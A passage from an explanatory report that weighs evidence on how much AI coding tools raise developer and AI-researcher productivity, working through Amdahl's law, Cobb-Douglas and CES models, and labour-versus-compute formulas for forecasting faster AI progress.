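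Such days are still a small minority. Even in the latest quarter, the work done on 75% of days would have taken less than 12 hours without AI. Epoch AI doesn't report an average that could be converted into a speedup.

The 24-hour cut-off also depends on how accurate the AI judges are. The judges closely agreed on which changes took more work, but for the typical pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. If all the estimates were double the true figure, a "24-hour" day would be a 12-hour day, which a determined engineer can manage by hand. A constant error wouldn't explain the rise over time. Increasingly wordy code might explain part of it, though Epoch AI instructed the judges to treat the number of lines as a weak signal.

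Like METR with its transcripts, Epoch AI treats the gap between estimated and actual hours as only an upper bound on the time saved.

### Twice as many pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) offers a better test of whether more code means more work done. It followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer publicly set a target of using AI to double productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company did not limit spending on AI tools.

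The company reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. That share therefore coincided with about twice as many pull requests per developer, far fewer than ten times as many.

AI may not have caused all of the doubling. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is a 1.46x gain, which combines a jump of about 12% when developers started using AI with a larger rise as they used it more. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once in early 2026. It could also have come from AI, for instance through automated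 code review or tools missing from the usage logs, so He and colleagues place the total effect between about 1.5x and 2.09x.

Even the lower end is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. When He and colleagues treated adoption as a single step, different statistical methods gave average gains from 1.14x to 1.42x. Heavy users gained about 3x and light users gained nothing, but this may be because productive people use AI more. AI use raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. This is consistent with the slowdown METR measured on decade-old projects.

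He and colleagues found little sign that developers had met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the number of files in each stayed about the same. The growth in lines is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR's developers also wrote about 1.74 times as many lines for the same tasks when they used AI. The steady number of files is stronger evidence, because splitting a job in two should usually leave fewer files in each half. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

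The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly, so quality did not visibly collapse. But bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times while new features grew 2.1 times, and it's unclear from the data whether the extra fixes repaired old mistakes or new ones made by AI. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while automated reviews rose from 19% to 84%. A company reverts a change only after someone notices a problem, so the slight drop in reverts is less reassuring when people review less of the code.

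Anthropic has also found that human review has become a bottleneck as the amount of code has grown. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. Anthropic estimates that such a reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website.

### From lines of code to software people use

Pull requests are still an early stage of making software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, traced the effect of AI through the later stages, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, before the tools were so widespread. Their estimates for developers who had adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and agents that work alone are:

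| What Demirer and colleagues counted | With all three kinds of AI tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

The same developers can appear to have gained 1,630% if one counts lines of code, or 30% if one counts releases, which are packaged versions of a program ready for people to use. Anthropic's 8x figure is based on lines, the measure that grew most among these developers. But lines don't always grow so much faster than other measures. At a company where developers review one another's code, He and colleagues used a model to estimate that lines changed per developer grew about 2.2x and pull requests about 1.8x.

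Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to work that people still do at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a launch. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort (how easily more of one makes up for less of the other) is 0.25. With a value that low, even unlimited AI-written code would raise the number of releases by only a limited amount.

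Demirer and colleagues may overestimate the gain from agents if people adopt them just as they begin a busy project. To guard against this, the researchers matched developers on their activity over the previous twelve weeks, and ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI as a check. They could also underestimate the gain by counting releases, because a release can contain more new features than it used to.

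They then looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. Releases of new apps had increased since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's store, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. MIT Sloan reports that neither downloads nor user reviews kept pace with the extra releases. A growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest number of users. These apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them.

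This last step matters less for AI research than the earlier ones. A researcher's filter for duplicate documents is useful if one team runs it, even if no customer downloads it. The data also exclude internal company software, which is most of what a lab's researchers write. But research code has its own bottlenecks, which are people's decisions and access to shared chips.

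## From more code to more research work per researcher

Writing code is only part of research, so eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research. Coding takes up half of the month for the researcher with the duplicate filter, so if nothing else changed, even instant coding could at most double that researcher's output. Amdahl's law, which engineers first used to work out how much a computer gains when part of a job runs faster, gives the general limit:

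speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − β) + β ÷ g)

Here β is the share of working time spent on coding before AI, and g is the coding uplift. If β is 50%, a coding uplift of 4x makes the whole job 1.6 times as fast, an uplift of 8x makes it 1.78 times as fast, and no uplift can make it more than twice as fast. AI 2027 assumes that an AI that only codes would make algorithmic progress 4 to 5 times as fast, which is well above that limit.

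### The dispute over Amdahl's law

The blogger Steve Newman raised this objection in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law* (2025), shortly after the scenario appeared. The forecast fits more than a century of unaided research into a few years, which Newman thought possible only if AI sped up nearly every part of the work. Besides running experiments, AI companies clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and test for safety, and some of these jobs will be harder to automate than others. In the comments, Newman gave an example with 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work. If AI barely helps with ten of them, those ten still take at least 1% of the original time. Progress then can't be more than 100 times as fast, which is well below AI 2027's later multipliers of 250x and 2,000x.

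Kokotajlo and Lifland had already answered a version of this objection with their example of an AI that chooses experiments superbly but can't carry them out. Newman granted that good choices could make up for some slow steps. But in the example, research is the product of just two factors, how good the experiments are and how fast people carry them out, and Newman thought real research had too many different parts for that. Newman also expected AI to learn to implement experiments long before it learned to choose them well.

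Ryan Greenblatt replied that Amdahl's law was the wrong objection to the largest multipliers. AI 2027 defines its superhuman AI researcher as an AI that does the whole job of the best human researchers, 30 times as fast, so no activity would remain at human speed. Even if the AI were no better than people at the ten activities that limit the speedup in Newman's example, it would do them 30 times as fast, which raises the cap from 100x to 3,000x. Greenblatt thought any real limit would have to come from scarce computing power. Newman agreed that the objection had mostly rested on a misreading of the milestones, and that the remaining disagreement was about how soon AI could reach them.

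That settles little about coding. Greenblatt accepted that the variety of research activities limits the gain from a superhuman coder, though perhaps not by enough to change the overall forecast much. The reply about better-chosen experiments doesn't help either, because choosing better experiments takes a skill that faster coding doesn't provide.

The 2x limit from Amdahl's law applies when the researcher does the same work as before, which makes it a limit on what METR calls the uplift on old tasks. But when code takes less time to write, the researcher can plan different work. Instead of testing two versions of the duplicate filter, they might test ten, with automatic checks for the mistakes that used to spoil results. If the extra code makes each hour of thinking more productive, output can more than double. The size of the gain depends on how well extra code can substitute for the other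 inputs to research, which are still scarce.

### Kwa's formula

Kwa, in the July 2026 note that analyzes Anthropic's code output, tries to estimate this from the amount of code people write. The starting point is the eightfold rise in merged code per contributor. Kwa first assumes a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard equation in economics for output that needs more than one input:

Y = C^β × O^(1−β)

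Y is research output, C is the amount of code, and O is the amount of everything else, such as thinking, reading and discussion. All three are multiples of their levels before AI. Kwa makes the pessimistic assumption that AI helps only with code. The best division of time in this model is the same before and after AI, so O stays at 1. If code output rises by a factor of M, researcher uplift is:

U = M^β

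With M at 8 and β at 0.5, U is √8, or 2.83x. Every doubling of code raises research output by 41%, so output has no upper limit, but reaching 4x would take 16 times as much code as before AI.

The 2.83x gain in value falls between METR's two measures of time saved. The researcher still codes for 80 hours, now at eight times the old speed. With AI, the old month's work would take 90 hours instead of 160, an uplift of 1.78x, as in Amdahl's law. The new month's work would have taken 720 hours without AI, an uplift of 4.5x. An employee could therefore truthfully report that AI made the month's work 4.5 times as fast, even though the research was worth only 2.83 times as much. METR uses the same equation in its example of an engineer who makes code changes five times as fast, and gets a 2.24x gain in value, between the 1.67x and 3x for time saved.

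### Why the answer barely depends on how replaceable thinking is

Cobb-Douglas makes a particular assumption about how well code can replace other work. To relax it, Kwa uses a more general equation with an elasticity of substitution, σ:

Y = [β × C^ρ + (1 − β) × O^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

When σ is 0, code and other work are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. When σ is high, they are more like butter and margarine. As σ approaches 1, the equation becomes Cobb-Douglas. If researchers divide their time in the most productive way, researcher uplift and code output are:

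U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ ÷ U^(σ−1)

Nobody outside Anthropic knows g or σ. But with M at 8 and β at 0.5, each value of σ implies one value of g, and therefore one value of U.

| σ | Implied coding uplift (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

The researcher's 160-hour month shows why U changes so little. When σ is 0.5, extra code is of limited use without more thinking, so the researcher codes for only about 27 hours. Producing eight times as much code in that time requires a coding uplift of 23x. The researcher then has 133 hours for everything else, up from 80, which raises output even though most of the additional code adds little. When σ is 2, code substitutes well for thinking, so the researcher codes for 133 hours. Producing eight times as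 much code then requires a coding uplift of only 4.8x, so AI helps much less per hour of coding.

The two effects cancel almost exactly because Anthropic's figure happens to be close to e², or about 7.4. Kwa shows that at this value of M, small changes in σ around 1 make no difference to U. With 4.4 times as much code, the same three values of σ would give 2.23x, 2.10x and 1.97x, which is still a narrow range.

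Coding speed alone would be a much poorer guide to researcher uplift. If Anthropic had measured a coding uplift of 8x instead of an eightfold rise in output, U would be 2.2x with σ at 0.5 and 4.5x with σ at 2. Kwa therefore prefers estimates based on code counts to those based on coding speed. In principle, the amount of code people choose to write reflects how much they value it, which timing them on assigned tasks does not measure.

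Kwa also uses the eightfold rise to rule out low values of σ. With σ at 0, the model reproduces the limit from Amdahl's law, and researchers would have no reason to write more than twice as much code as before. With σ at 0.3, an eightfold rise would require coding to be about 114 times as fast and take up only 3.5% of working time, or less than six hours a month. Kwa finds this implausible and concludes that σ is at least 0.5, which implies a coding uplift of no more than about 23x. Consistent with this, the transcripts that METR analyzed showed time savings of at most about 13x on AI-assisted tasks, although the transcripts were from January 2026, when the models were weaker.

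This argument assumes that researchers write extra code only when it is the best use of their time. One reader of Kwa's note pointed out that someone confident that code is a poor replacement for thinking could instead conclude that Anthropic's staff are writing too much code. Demirer and colleagues provide some evidence for that premise. In their study of GitHub developers, they estimated an elasticity of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. If σ were that low in Kwa's model, coding would have to be about 270 times as fast to explain eight times as much code. Their study looked at how code becomes released software, so the estimate may not apply to research. But if something close to it does, much of the new code must be worth less than the model assumes.

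### The share of time spent coding

The result is much more sensitive to β. Kwa uses 50% because it was about the median of what people considered reasonable when asked, but is quite unsure of it and says a fuller analysis should vary it, which is easy with the simple formula. The last column below uses 4.4 times as much code, which is the eightfold rise after the central correction for wordiness.

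| Share of time spent coding before AI (β) | U with 8x code | U with 4.4x code |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.68x | 1.45x |
| 33% | 2.00x | 1.64x |
| 40% | 2.30x | 1.81x |
| 50% | 2.83x | 2.10x |
| 60% | 3.48x | 2.43x |

Kwa's main claim is that every version of the model gives a researcher uplift above 2x if new code is equivalent to old code. In the simple version, that holds only if coding took up more than a third of the job before AI. A research engineer who maintains training software could easily have spent more than a third of their time coding, while a senior scientist who mostly planned experiments and read results could have spent less. Anthropic's eightfold average covers everyone who merges code, so β should be averaged over the same people, but nobody has published that average.

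### More help with unimportant code

AI probably speeds up writing throwaway scripts and plots more than writing the code that controls a large training run, where a mistake is expensive. Kwa models this by dividing code into low-stakes and high-stakes kinds that are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. In the model, the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code, so a 27x speedup on low-stakes code would mean a 3x speedup on high-stakes code.

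| Low-stakes share of coding time before AI | Speedup on low-stakes code | Speedup on high-stakes code | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.4x | 2.1x | 2.33x |
| 50% | 22.6x | 2.8x | 2.49x |
| 30% | 44.9x | 3.6x | 2.66x |

This lowers U from 2.83x to between 2.3x and 2.7x. Kwa rejects shares below 30% because they would require even larger speedups on low-stakes code, and shares above 90% because researchers at leading labs spend a lot of time on careful work such as large experiments and code review.

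U is highest when low-stakes code was the smallest part of the job. Getting eight times as much code then requires a very large speedup on low-stakes code, and the cube-root rule gives high-stakes code a larger speedup too. The rule is an assumption, and without it the result can be much lower. Suppose low-stakes code was a quarter of all coding and an eighth of the whole job, and AI helped with nothing else. An eightfold rise in code would then require a 29x speedup on low-stakes code, and the Cobb-Douglas calculation gives 29^(1/8), or about 1.5x. Kwa considers such a case unlikely because Anthropic's staff now write very little code by hand, so AI must be helping with some high-stakes code as well.

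### Wordy code

If AI uses more lines than people do for the same job, M is too high. If AI code is w times as wordy as human code, correcting for this in the simple formula with β at 50% divides U by √w, so wordiness inflates the research estimate less than the code count. U would fall from 2.83x to below 2x only if AI code were more than twice as wordy as human code.

METR's first trial put wordiness at about 1.83x, which reduces the rise in code to 4.4x and U to 2.1x. In the version of the model where AI speeds up important code less, Kwa gets 1.84x to 2.08x. In the simple formula, the trial's confidence interval for wordiness, 1.22x to 2.57x, gives a U of 2.6x to 1.8x, so uncertainty about wordiness alone could put the estimate above or below 2x.

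Readers of the note thought the uncertainty could be reduced with little effort. One suggestion was to take large samples of human and AI code, have an AI delete as many lines as possible from each without changing what the code does, and compare how much is left. Anthropic could run this test on its own research code, which may be wordier than its product code because researchers have less reason to tidy it.

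### Barely useful code

New code can also be concise and work well but hardly matter. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, show that the time saved on "Cadillac tasks" can overstate the gain in value by any factor. For example, one of them started building personal apps once Claude could produce a working one in a single attempt. Each app took minutes instead of months, which felt like a huge gain. But they had built almost no apps before, which suggests that the apps weren't worth much.

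Kwa's model allows for some of this, because each additional line of code is worth less than the one before. The model would still overestimate U if people wrote more low-value code than it predicts. If half the new total were worthless, M would fall from 8 to 4 and U from 2.83x to 2x. If the code were also 1.83 times as wordy, M would be about 2.2 and U about 1.5x.

Kwa suggests a minimum value for such code. Suppose AI lets a researcher build a dashboard in one hour that would have taken 25 by hand. A researcher who builds it instead of spending the hour on important coding must think the dashboard is worth at least as much. Each of the 25 hours of manual work it replaces is then worth at least 4% of an hour of important coding. Kwa thinks most people get less than a 25x speedup on such tasks, so 4% is a rough minimum. That is too low to support the estimate if these tasks make up most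 of the new code, and the argument applies only to researchers who choose their tasks sensibly.

METR found a related problem in an economy-wide estimate of AI's effect. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) calculated that the Claude chatbot raises productivity by about 17%, because people use it for about 11% of work (weighted by wages) and it cuts the time for those tasks by 80%. That calculation also assumes an elasticity of 1. METR thinks the result is probably too high, because people choose the particular jobs that AI does best. Someone may use AI to draft one memo in a fifth of the time without being able to draft every memo that fast. "Code" is also a broad category, and Kwa's division into two kinds only partly accounts for the differences within it.

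### Coding because it is enjoyable

The model assumes that researchers divide their time to get the most research done. Kwa calls this somewhat dubious, since convenience, company policy and fun also affect how they spend their time. Working with coding agents, for example, can be more enjoyable than reading papers or planning an experiment.

Suppose the best split were still 80 hours of coding and 80 of other work, but the researcher coded for 120 hours because it was fun. With eight times as much code, as before, but half as much other work, Cobb-Douglas gives a U of √(8 × 0.5), or 2x, instead of 2.83x. Kwa expects this problem to grow as AI improves, whereas wordiness should stay closer to a constant factor.

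One reader also suspected that people at Anthropic have some incentive to produce code for its own sake, because the company publicizes how much they write. People can enjoy adding to a publicized total even if they aren't rewarded for writing more lines.

### The 2.5x estimate and its critics

Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents alone give Anthropic's researchers an uplift of about 2.5x, and he thinks the true figure is probably above 2x. For it to be lower, wordiness, barely useful code or poor use of time would need to have a very large effect, and AI would also need to help little with anything except code. Kwa finds each of the three problems plausible but doubts that together they are large enough.

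The estimate could be too low because it leaves out AI's help with other work and further growth in code output. If AI also made the rest of the job 1.3 times as fast, the simple formula would give 3.22x instead of 2.83x. If code output kept growing to ten times its old level by the end of June 2026, as Kwa's extrapolation suggests, the formula would give about 3.2x even if AI didn't speed up the rest of the job.

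Even so, 2.5x seems somewhat high for coding agents alone. With β at 50%, it corresponds to 6.25 times as much useful code, only about a fifth less than Anthropic's eightfold rise. The central correction for wordiness, dividing by 1.83, would remove almost half of the rise, before any allowance for barely useful code or for people coding because they enjoy it. Kwa's argument that wordiness can't explain most of the recent growth is a good reason not to divide by much more than 2, but it is compatible with this correction.

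Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR also disagree with the conclusion. Nate Rush finds an uplift of 2x for a single researcher plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from one measurement. Rush argues that if AI code were 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it had very little value, Anthropic would be producing closer to 2.5 times as much real code. The simple formula would then give about 1.6x, close to the 1.55x that Greenblatt had estimated for Mythos by a different method. Rush is also more worried than Kwa about which employees the average covers. Kwa presents the note as personal opinion and says that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did. METR (2026) describes its notes as unpolished and less thoroughly reviewed than its other research.

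Several readers doubted that more code at Anthropic meant more research. One thought that most of the code that barely helped research was probably product code for tools such as Claude Code. Such code makes sense for a company that wants customers, but it doesn't help anyone find better training methods. Another reader, who uses agents to build software, said the main bottleneck was now product ideas. The team could test more ideas at lower cost, but found good ones about as often as before. If research ideas are equally scarce, σ is low and the gain from coding may be close to the limit from Amdahl's law.

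Anthropic could settle much of this by recording how its researchers spend their time. In Kwa's model, if the share of time they spend coding had stayed near its old level, that would suggest σ is close to 1, while a sharp fall would suggest that researchers had run into other bottlenecks. If the records went back to before coding agents arrived, they would also show what β was for the people who do the research.

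## From more research work to faster AI progress

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If everyone at an AI company worked twice as fast on the same chips, each experiment would get half as much computing power. Progress would speed up, because researchers would have more ideas to choose from and more time to think about each result, but its pace wouldn't double.

### A formula for labour and compute

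Greenblatt estimates the size of this gain in an appendix to the Redwood Research post on Mythos. The estimate starts from a simple case. If researchers worked X times as fast and also had X times as much experiment compute, algorithmic progress would go X times as fast. Greenblatt then splits the effect between the two inputs:

P = L^0.55 × C^0.45

The equation is P = L^0.55 × C^0.45, where P is the speedup in algorithmic progress, L is researcher uplift, and C is the factor by which experiment compute has grown. This is a Cobb-Douglas equation, the kind Kwa uses to combine code with other research work. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the speed of progress. If compute stays fixed, doubling L speeds up progress by 1.46x, and an L of 4x speeds it up by about 2.14x.

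Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and finds it somewhat plausible that they are 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute, or the reverse. A researcher uplift of 4x would speed up algorithmic progress by 2.6x in the first case and 1.5x in the second. Greenblatt expects the formula to work only for changes of less than about 30x in either input.

L is a serial uplift, so an estimate of extra workers has to be converted first. The AI Futures Project's model does this with a square root: having N times as many workers is about as useful as the existing workers going √N times as fast. Four times as many researchers would count as an L of 2x and would speed up algorithmic progress by 1.46x. Around the start of 2026, the project's median estimate was that AI was as useful as having 1.8 times as many software engineers, which is a serial uplift of 1.34x on the engineers' part of the work.

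### What supports the exponents

Nobody has measured the exponents experimentally, for example by speeding up a lab's researchers while holding its chips fixed, so the evidence is mostly expert opinion. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews with AI researchers about a future with abundant research labour. Most thought the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run. One said a shortage of chips was already delaying experiments, so abundant labour would not produce an enormous speedup. These answers suggest the labour exponent is well below 1, but they don't give its value.

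Some earlier guesses imply a value for the labour exponent. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected progress to go about 7 times as fast if researchers did everything 30 times as fast on the same chips, which implies an exponent of 0.57, very close to Greenblatt's. The five lab employees surveyed in March 2024 considered 30 copies of every employee, each working at 30 times human speed. By the square-root rule, that is a serial uplift of about 164x. Their direct estimate of a 5x speedup implies an exponent of 0.32. Multiplying their separate factors gives 14x, which implies 0.52.

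The forecasters borrow from one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be. Greenblatt describes the formula as a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model with somewhat different constants. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its model's values are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* estimates that fully automated AI research would make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. This estimate is based partly on surveys of AI researchers and a simple Cobb-Douglas model, so it is not an independent check either.

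Cobb-Douglas may also be the wrong equation. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a more general one, in which the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour and research compute can replace each other. If σ is below 1, speeding up researchers eventually adds almost nothing to progress without more compute.

Spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 gives two very different values of σ, depending on how one measures compute. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, yet the companies didn't shift their research budgets towards staff, which suggests that chips replace people easily, with a σ of about 2.6. But the best models also grew, so an experiment near their size became more expensive. If researchers need such experiments, the companies were spending more and more on something staff couldn't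 replace, and the estimate of σ is about zero. Much of the data is guesswork, including an assumption that every company had the same ratio of research compute to training compute throughout.

A σ near zero would mean that researchers and chips are useful only in nearly fixed proportions, which is hard to reconcile with the field's recent history. A few years ago, leading companies had perhaps a hundredth of the compute they have now, and more researchers would probably still have helped. If σ were near zero, the growth in compute since then should have left these companies with many idle chips and a severe shortage of researchers, which doesn't fit how they have spent their money.

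*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that experiment compute alone drives algorithmic progress, the opposite extreme from a labour-driven model. In that model, the labour exponent is zero, so coding agents don't speed up progress at all. The paper makes this assumption because it is plausible and simplifies the mathematics, and doesn't present it as a measured result.

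The exponents could also change. The AI Futures Project notes that a company with vast amounts of AI labour could move into research that needs fewer chips. Its model does not include this shift.

### The researcher uplift each multiplier requires

With experiment compute held fixed, C is 1, and rearranging the formula gives the uplift that a given multiplier requires:

L = P^(1 ÷ labour exponent)

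| Multiplier in AI 2027 | Exponent 0.7 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x (early 2026) | 1.8x | 2.1x | 2.25x | 3.9x |
| 1.9x (end of 2026) | 2.5x | 3.2x | 3.6x | 8.5x |
| 3x (January 2027) | 4.8x | 7.4x | 9x | 39x |
| 4x (March 2027) | 7.2x | 12x | 16x | 102x |
| 5x (takeoff forecast's superhuman coder) | 10x | 19x | 25x | 214x |

Reaching the multiplier AI 2027 assumes for early 2026 would take a researcher uplift of 2x to 4x, depending on the exponent. For a superhuman coder, the choice of exponent changes the required uplift more than twentyfold, and the largest figures are well outside the range in which Greenblatt trusts the formula.

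The bottom rows are another check on whether coding alone could produce a multiplier of 4x or 5x. If coding is half of the job and AI yields 100 times as much useful code, Kwa's simple formula gives a researcher uplift of √100, or 10x. With an exponent of 0.55, that makes algorithmic progress about 3.5 times as fast, which is a little below the story's 4x and well below the takeoff forecast's 5x. The savings Kokotajlo and Lifland expect from smaller experiments and less waste can't simply be added to this, because they are ways of replacing chips with labour, which the exponent is already supposed to account for.

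### Cotra's chain from overall progress to researcher uplift

Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration applies to overall capability progress, which includes the effect of training compute. METR found that this progress had roughly doubled at Anthropic compared with an earlier period, probably mostly because of AI. Cotra starts from a doubling and estimates the researcher uplift needed to produce it.

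The first step is from overall progress to algorithms. Anthropic sometimes calls algorithmic improvements "compute multipliers", because a better training method is worth as much as some multiple of the compute. Capability in this model depends on the product of these multipliers and training compute, so their contributions to the pace of progress add up. If algorithms normally account for a share a of progress, and training compute keeps growing at its old pace, then:

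overall speedup = a × P + (1 − a)

To double overall progress, P must be 3x if algorithms account for half of that progress, and 2.5x if they account for two thirds. Cotra widens this range to 2x to 3x because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

The second step converts the algorithmic speedup, P, into researcher uplift. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute are about equally important, which makes the labour exponent 0.5. Researcher uplift is therefore the square of P, or 4x to 9x. Cotra then raises the estimate to perhaps 10x, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

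Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have matched a 10x uplift by hiring any number of people. Under the square-root rule, it would have needed a hundred times as many people.

### How sturdy the links are

The first link depends on how much of AI progress comes from algorithms, and estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. According to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, the standard estimate is that the training compute needed for a given capability fell about threefold each year between 2012 and 2023. That estimate covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. MIRI's own estimate, which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes later stages, is roughly 16-fold to 60-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds estimates for pre-training of several-fold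 a year but advises against trusting the specific numbers.

The first link isn't very sensitive to how fast algorithms improve. Suppose training compute triples every year. If algorithms also improve threefold, they account for half of progress, and P must be 3x to double the overall pace. P must be 2.4x if they improve 16-fold and 2.3x if they improve 60-fold. A twentyfold disagreement therefore changes the required P by less than a quarter. MIRI's figures may also be too high here, since they measure how much less compute later models need to match an existing capability, which could be easier than reaching a new one. If algorithms accounted for only a third of progress, P would have to be 4x, and the required researcher uplift would be 16x.

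The exponent matters much more. The table below shows the researcher uplift needed for a doubling, assuming that experiment compute stays on its old trend and ideas don't become harder to find.

| What doubles | Required P | Exponent 0.7 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress | 2x | 2.7x | 3.5x | 4x | 10x |
| Overall progress, if algorithms are two thirds | 2.5x | 3.7x | 5.3x | 6.3x | 21x |
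| Overall progress, if algorithms are half | 3x | 4.8x | 7.4x | 9x | 39x |

Greenblatt attributes two thirds of progress to algorithms and uses the 0.55 exponent, which gives 5.3x. Greenblatt puts the AI Futures Project's model at roughly 8x, close to the 7.4x in the bottom row, where algorithms account for half of progress.

Kwa gets a lower requirement, about 3.5x, by applying Greenblatt's formula directly to what Kwa calls overall R&D, without the step for training compute. This is correct for an AI 2027 multiplier of 2x, which covers only algorithmic progress, but Kwa compares the result with Anthropic's threshold, which covers overall progress. A researcher uplift of 3.5x would speed up overall progress by only 1.67x if algorithms account for two thirds of it, or 1.5x if they account for half. So if the rest of Greenblatt's model is right, Kwa's guess of about 3.5x for Anthropic's threshold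 is too low.

The doubling is also uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3x to 3x. If AI caused all of the acceleration, Cotra's first two steps turn the low end into a researcher uplift of 2.1x to 2.6x and the high end into 16x to 25x. The chain includes a squaring step, which magnifies errors in the starting figure. It also measures uplift relative to the earlier period, when researchers already had some help from AI. If that help gave a 1.2x uplift, an additional 4x to 9x would be 4.8x to 10.8x compared with no AI.

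In Greenblatt's April estimate for Mythos, a researcher uplift of 1.55x makes algorithmic progress 1.27x faster and overall progress only 1.18x faster. This fits Mowshowitz's report that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. For AI alone to have doubled the speed of overall progress by October, researcher uplift would have had to more than triple, unless the April estimate or the formula was wrong.

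### Ideas that become harder to find

Greenblatt's formula describes progress at a single moment and leaves out diminishing returns to research effort. A standard economic model of research, which *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* also uses, includes them:

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ ÷ A^d

A is the quality of the algorithms and E is the research effort spent on them. If d is above zero, the same effort produces a smaller percentage improvement as the algorithms get better. Companies have kept up a steady pace by adding people and chips every year. To keep up a faster pace, they need research effort to grow faster too.

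Suppose, for illustration, that effort normally has to double each year to keep algorithms improving at a steady rate, and that λ is 1, so twice the effort gives twice the pace. People and chips continue to grow on the old trend. AI then raises the pace of algorithmic progress to 2.5 times its old level, which doubles overall progress if algorithms account for two thirds of it. After six months, the company has made fifteen months' worth of normal algorithmic progress, so new ideas are as hard to find as they would normally have been nine months later. To sustain the faster pace, AI also has to offset those nine months of added difficulty.

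| Time at the faster pace | Effort relative to the old trend | Researcher uplift, with exponent 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.5x | 6.3x |
| 3 months | 3.2x | 10.5x |
| 6 months | 4.2x | 18x |
| 12 months | 7.1x | 50x |

In this example, Cotra's 10x would sustain the faster pace for only about three months. The assumed yearly doubling is plausible, because Kwa says that compute is tripling every year, which by itself raises research effort about 1.6 times a year under Greenblatt's exponents, and hiring adds to that. Even if effort needed to grow only 1.6 times a year, the required uplift after six months would be about 13x. So Cotra's last step looks too small if the faster pace has lasted more than a few months, unless Anthropic also bought chips faster than before.

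Diminishing returns also make the AI 2027 multiplier larger than the speedup over an earlier year. Six months into the example, algorithms are improving at 2.5 times the old pace. Without AI, they would be improving at about 60% of the old pace, so the multiplier is 4.2x. The uplifts required for the scenario's multipliers don't need to be corrected for ideas getting harder to find, because researchers without AI would face the same difficulty.

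The timelines model behind AI 2027 didn't properly account for diminishing returns. The AI Futures Project says the model implicitly assumed that a permanent 2x uplift would double the growth rate of software efficiency forever. Correcting this and lowering the estimated uplift from AI that can't yet do all the coding made the model's date for a superhuman coder about two years later. The old model also treated labour as the only input to software progress, and adding experiment compute delayed the date by roughly another year.

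Better algorithms also make AI better at research, which works against diminishing returns. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that the research effort needed to improve AI software has probably grown more slowly than the software has improved. In Forethought's model, AI that did all AI research could then keep accelerating progress even with a fixed supply of chips. AI that only writes code creates a weaker feedback loop, because people still do part of the work. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

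### When the supply of chips grows too

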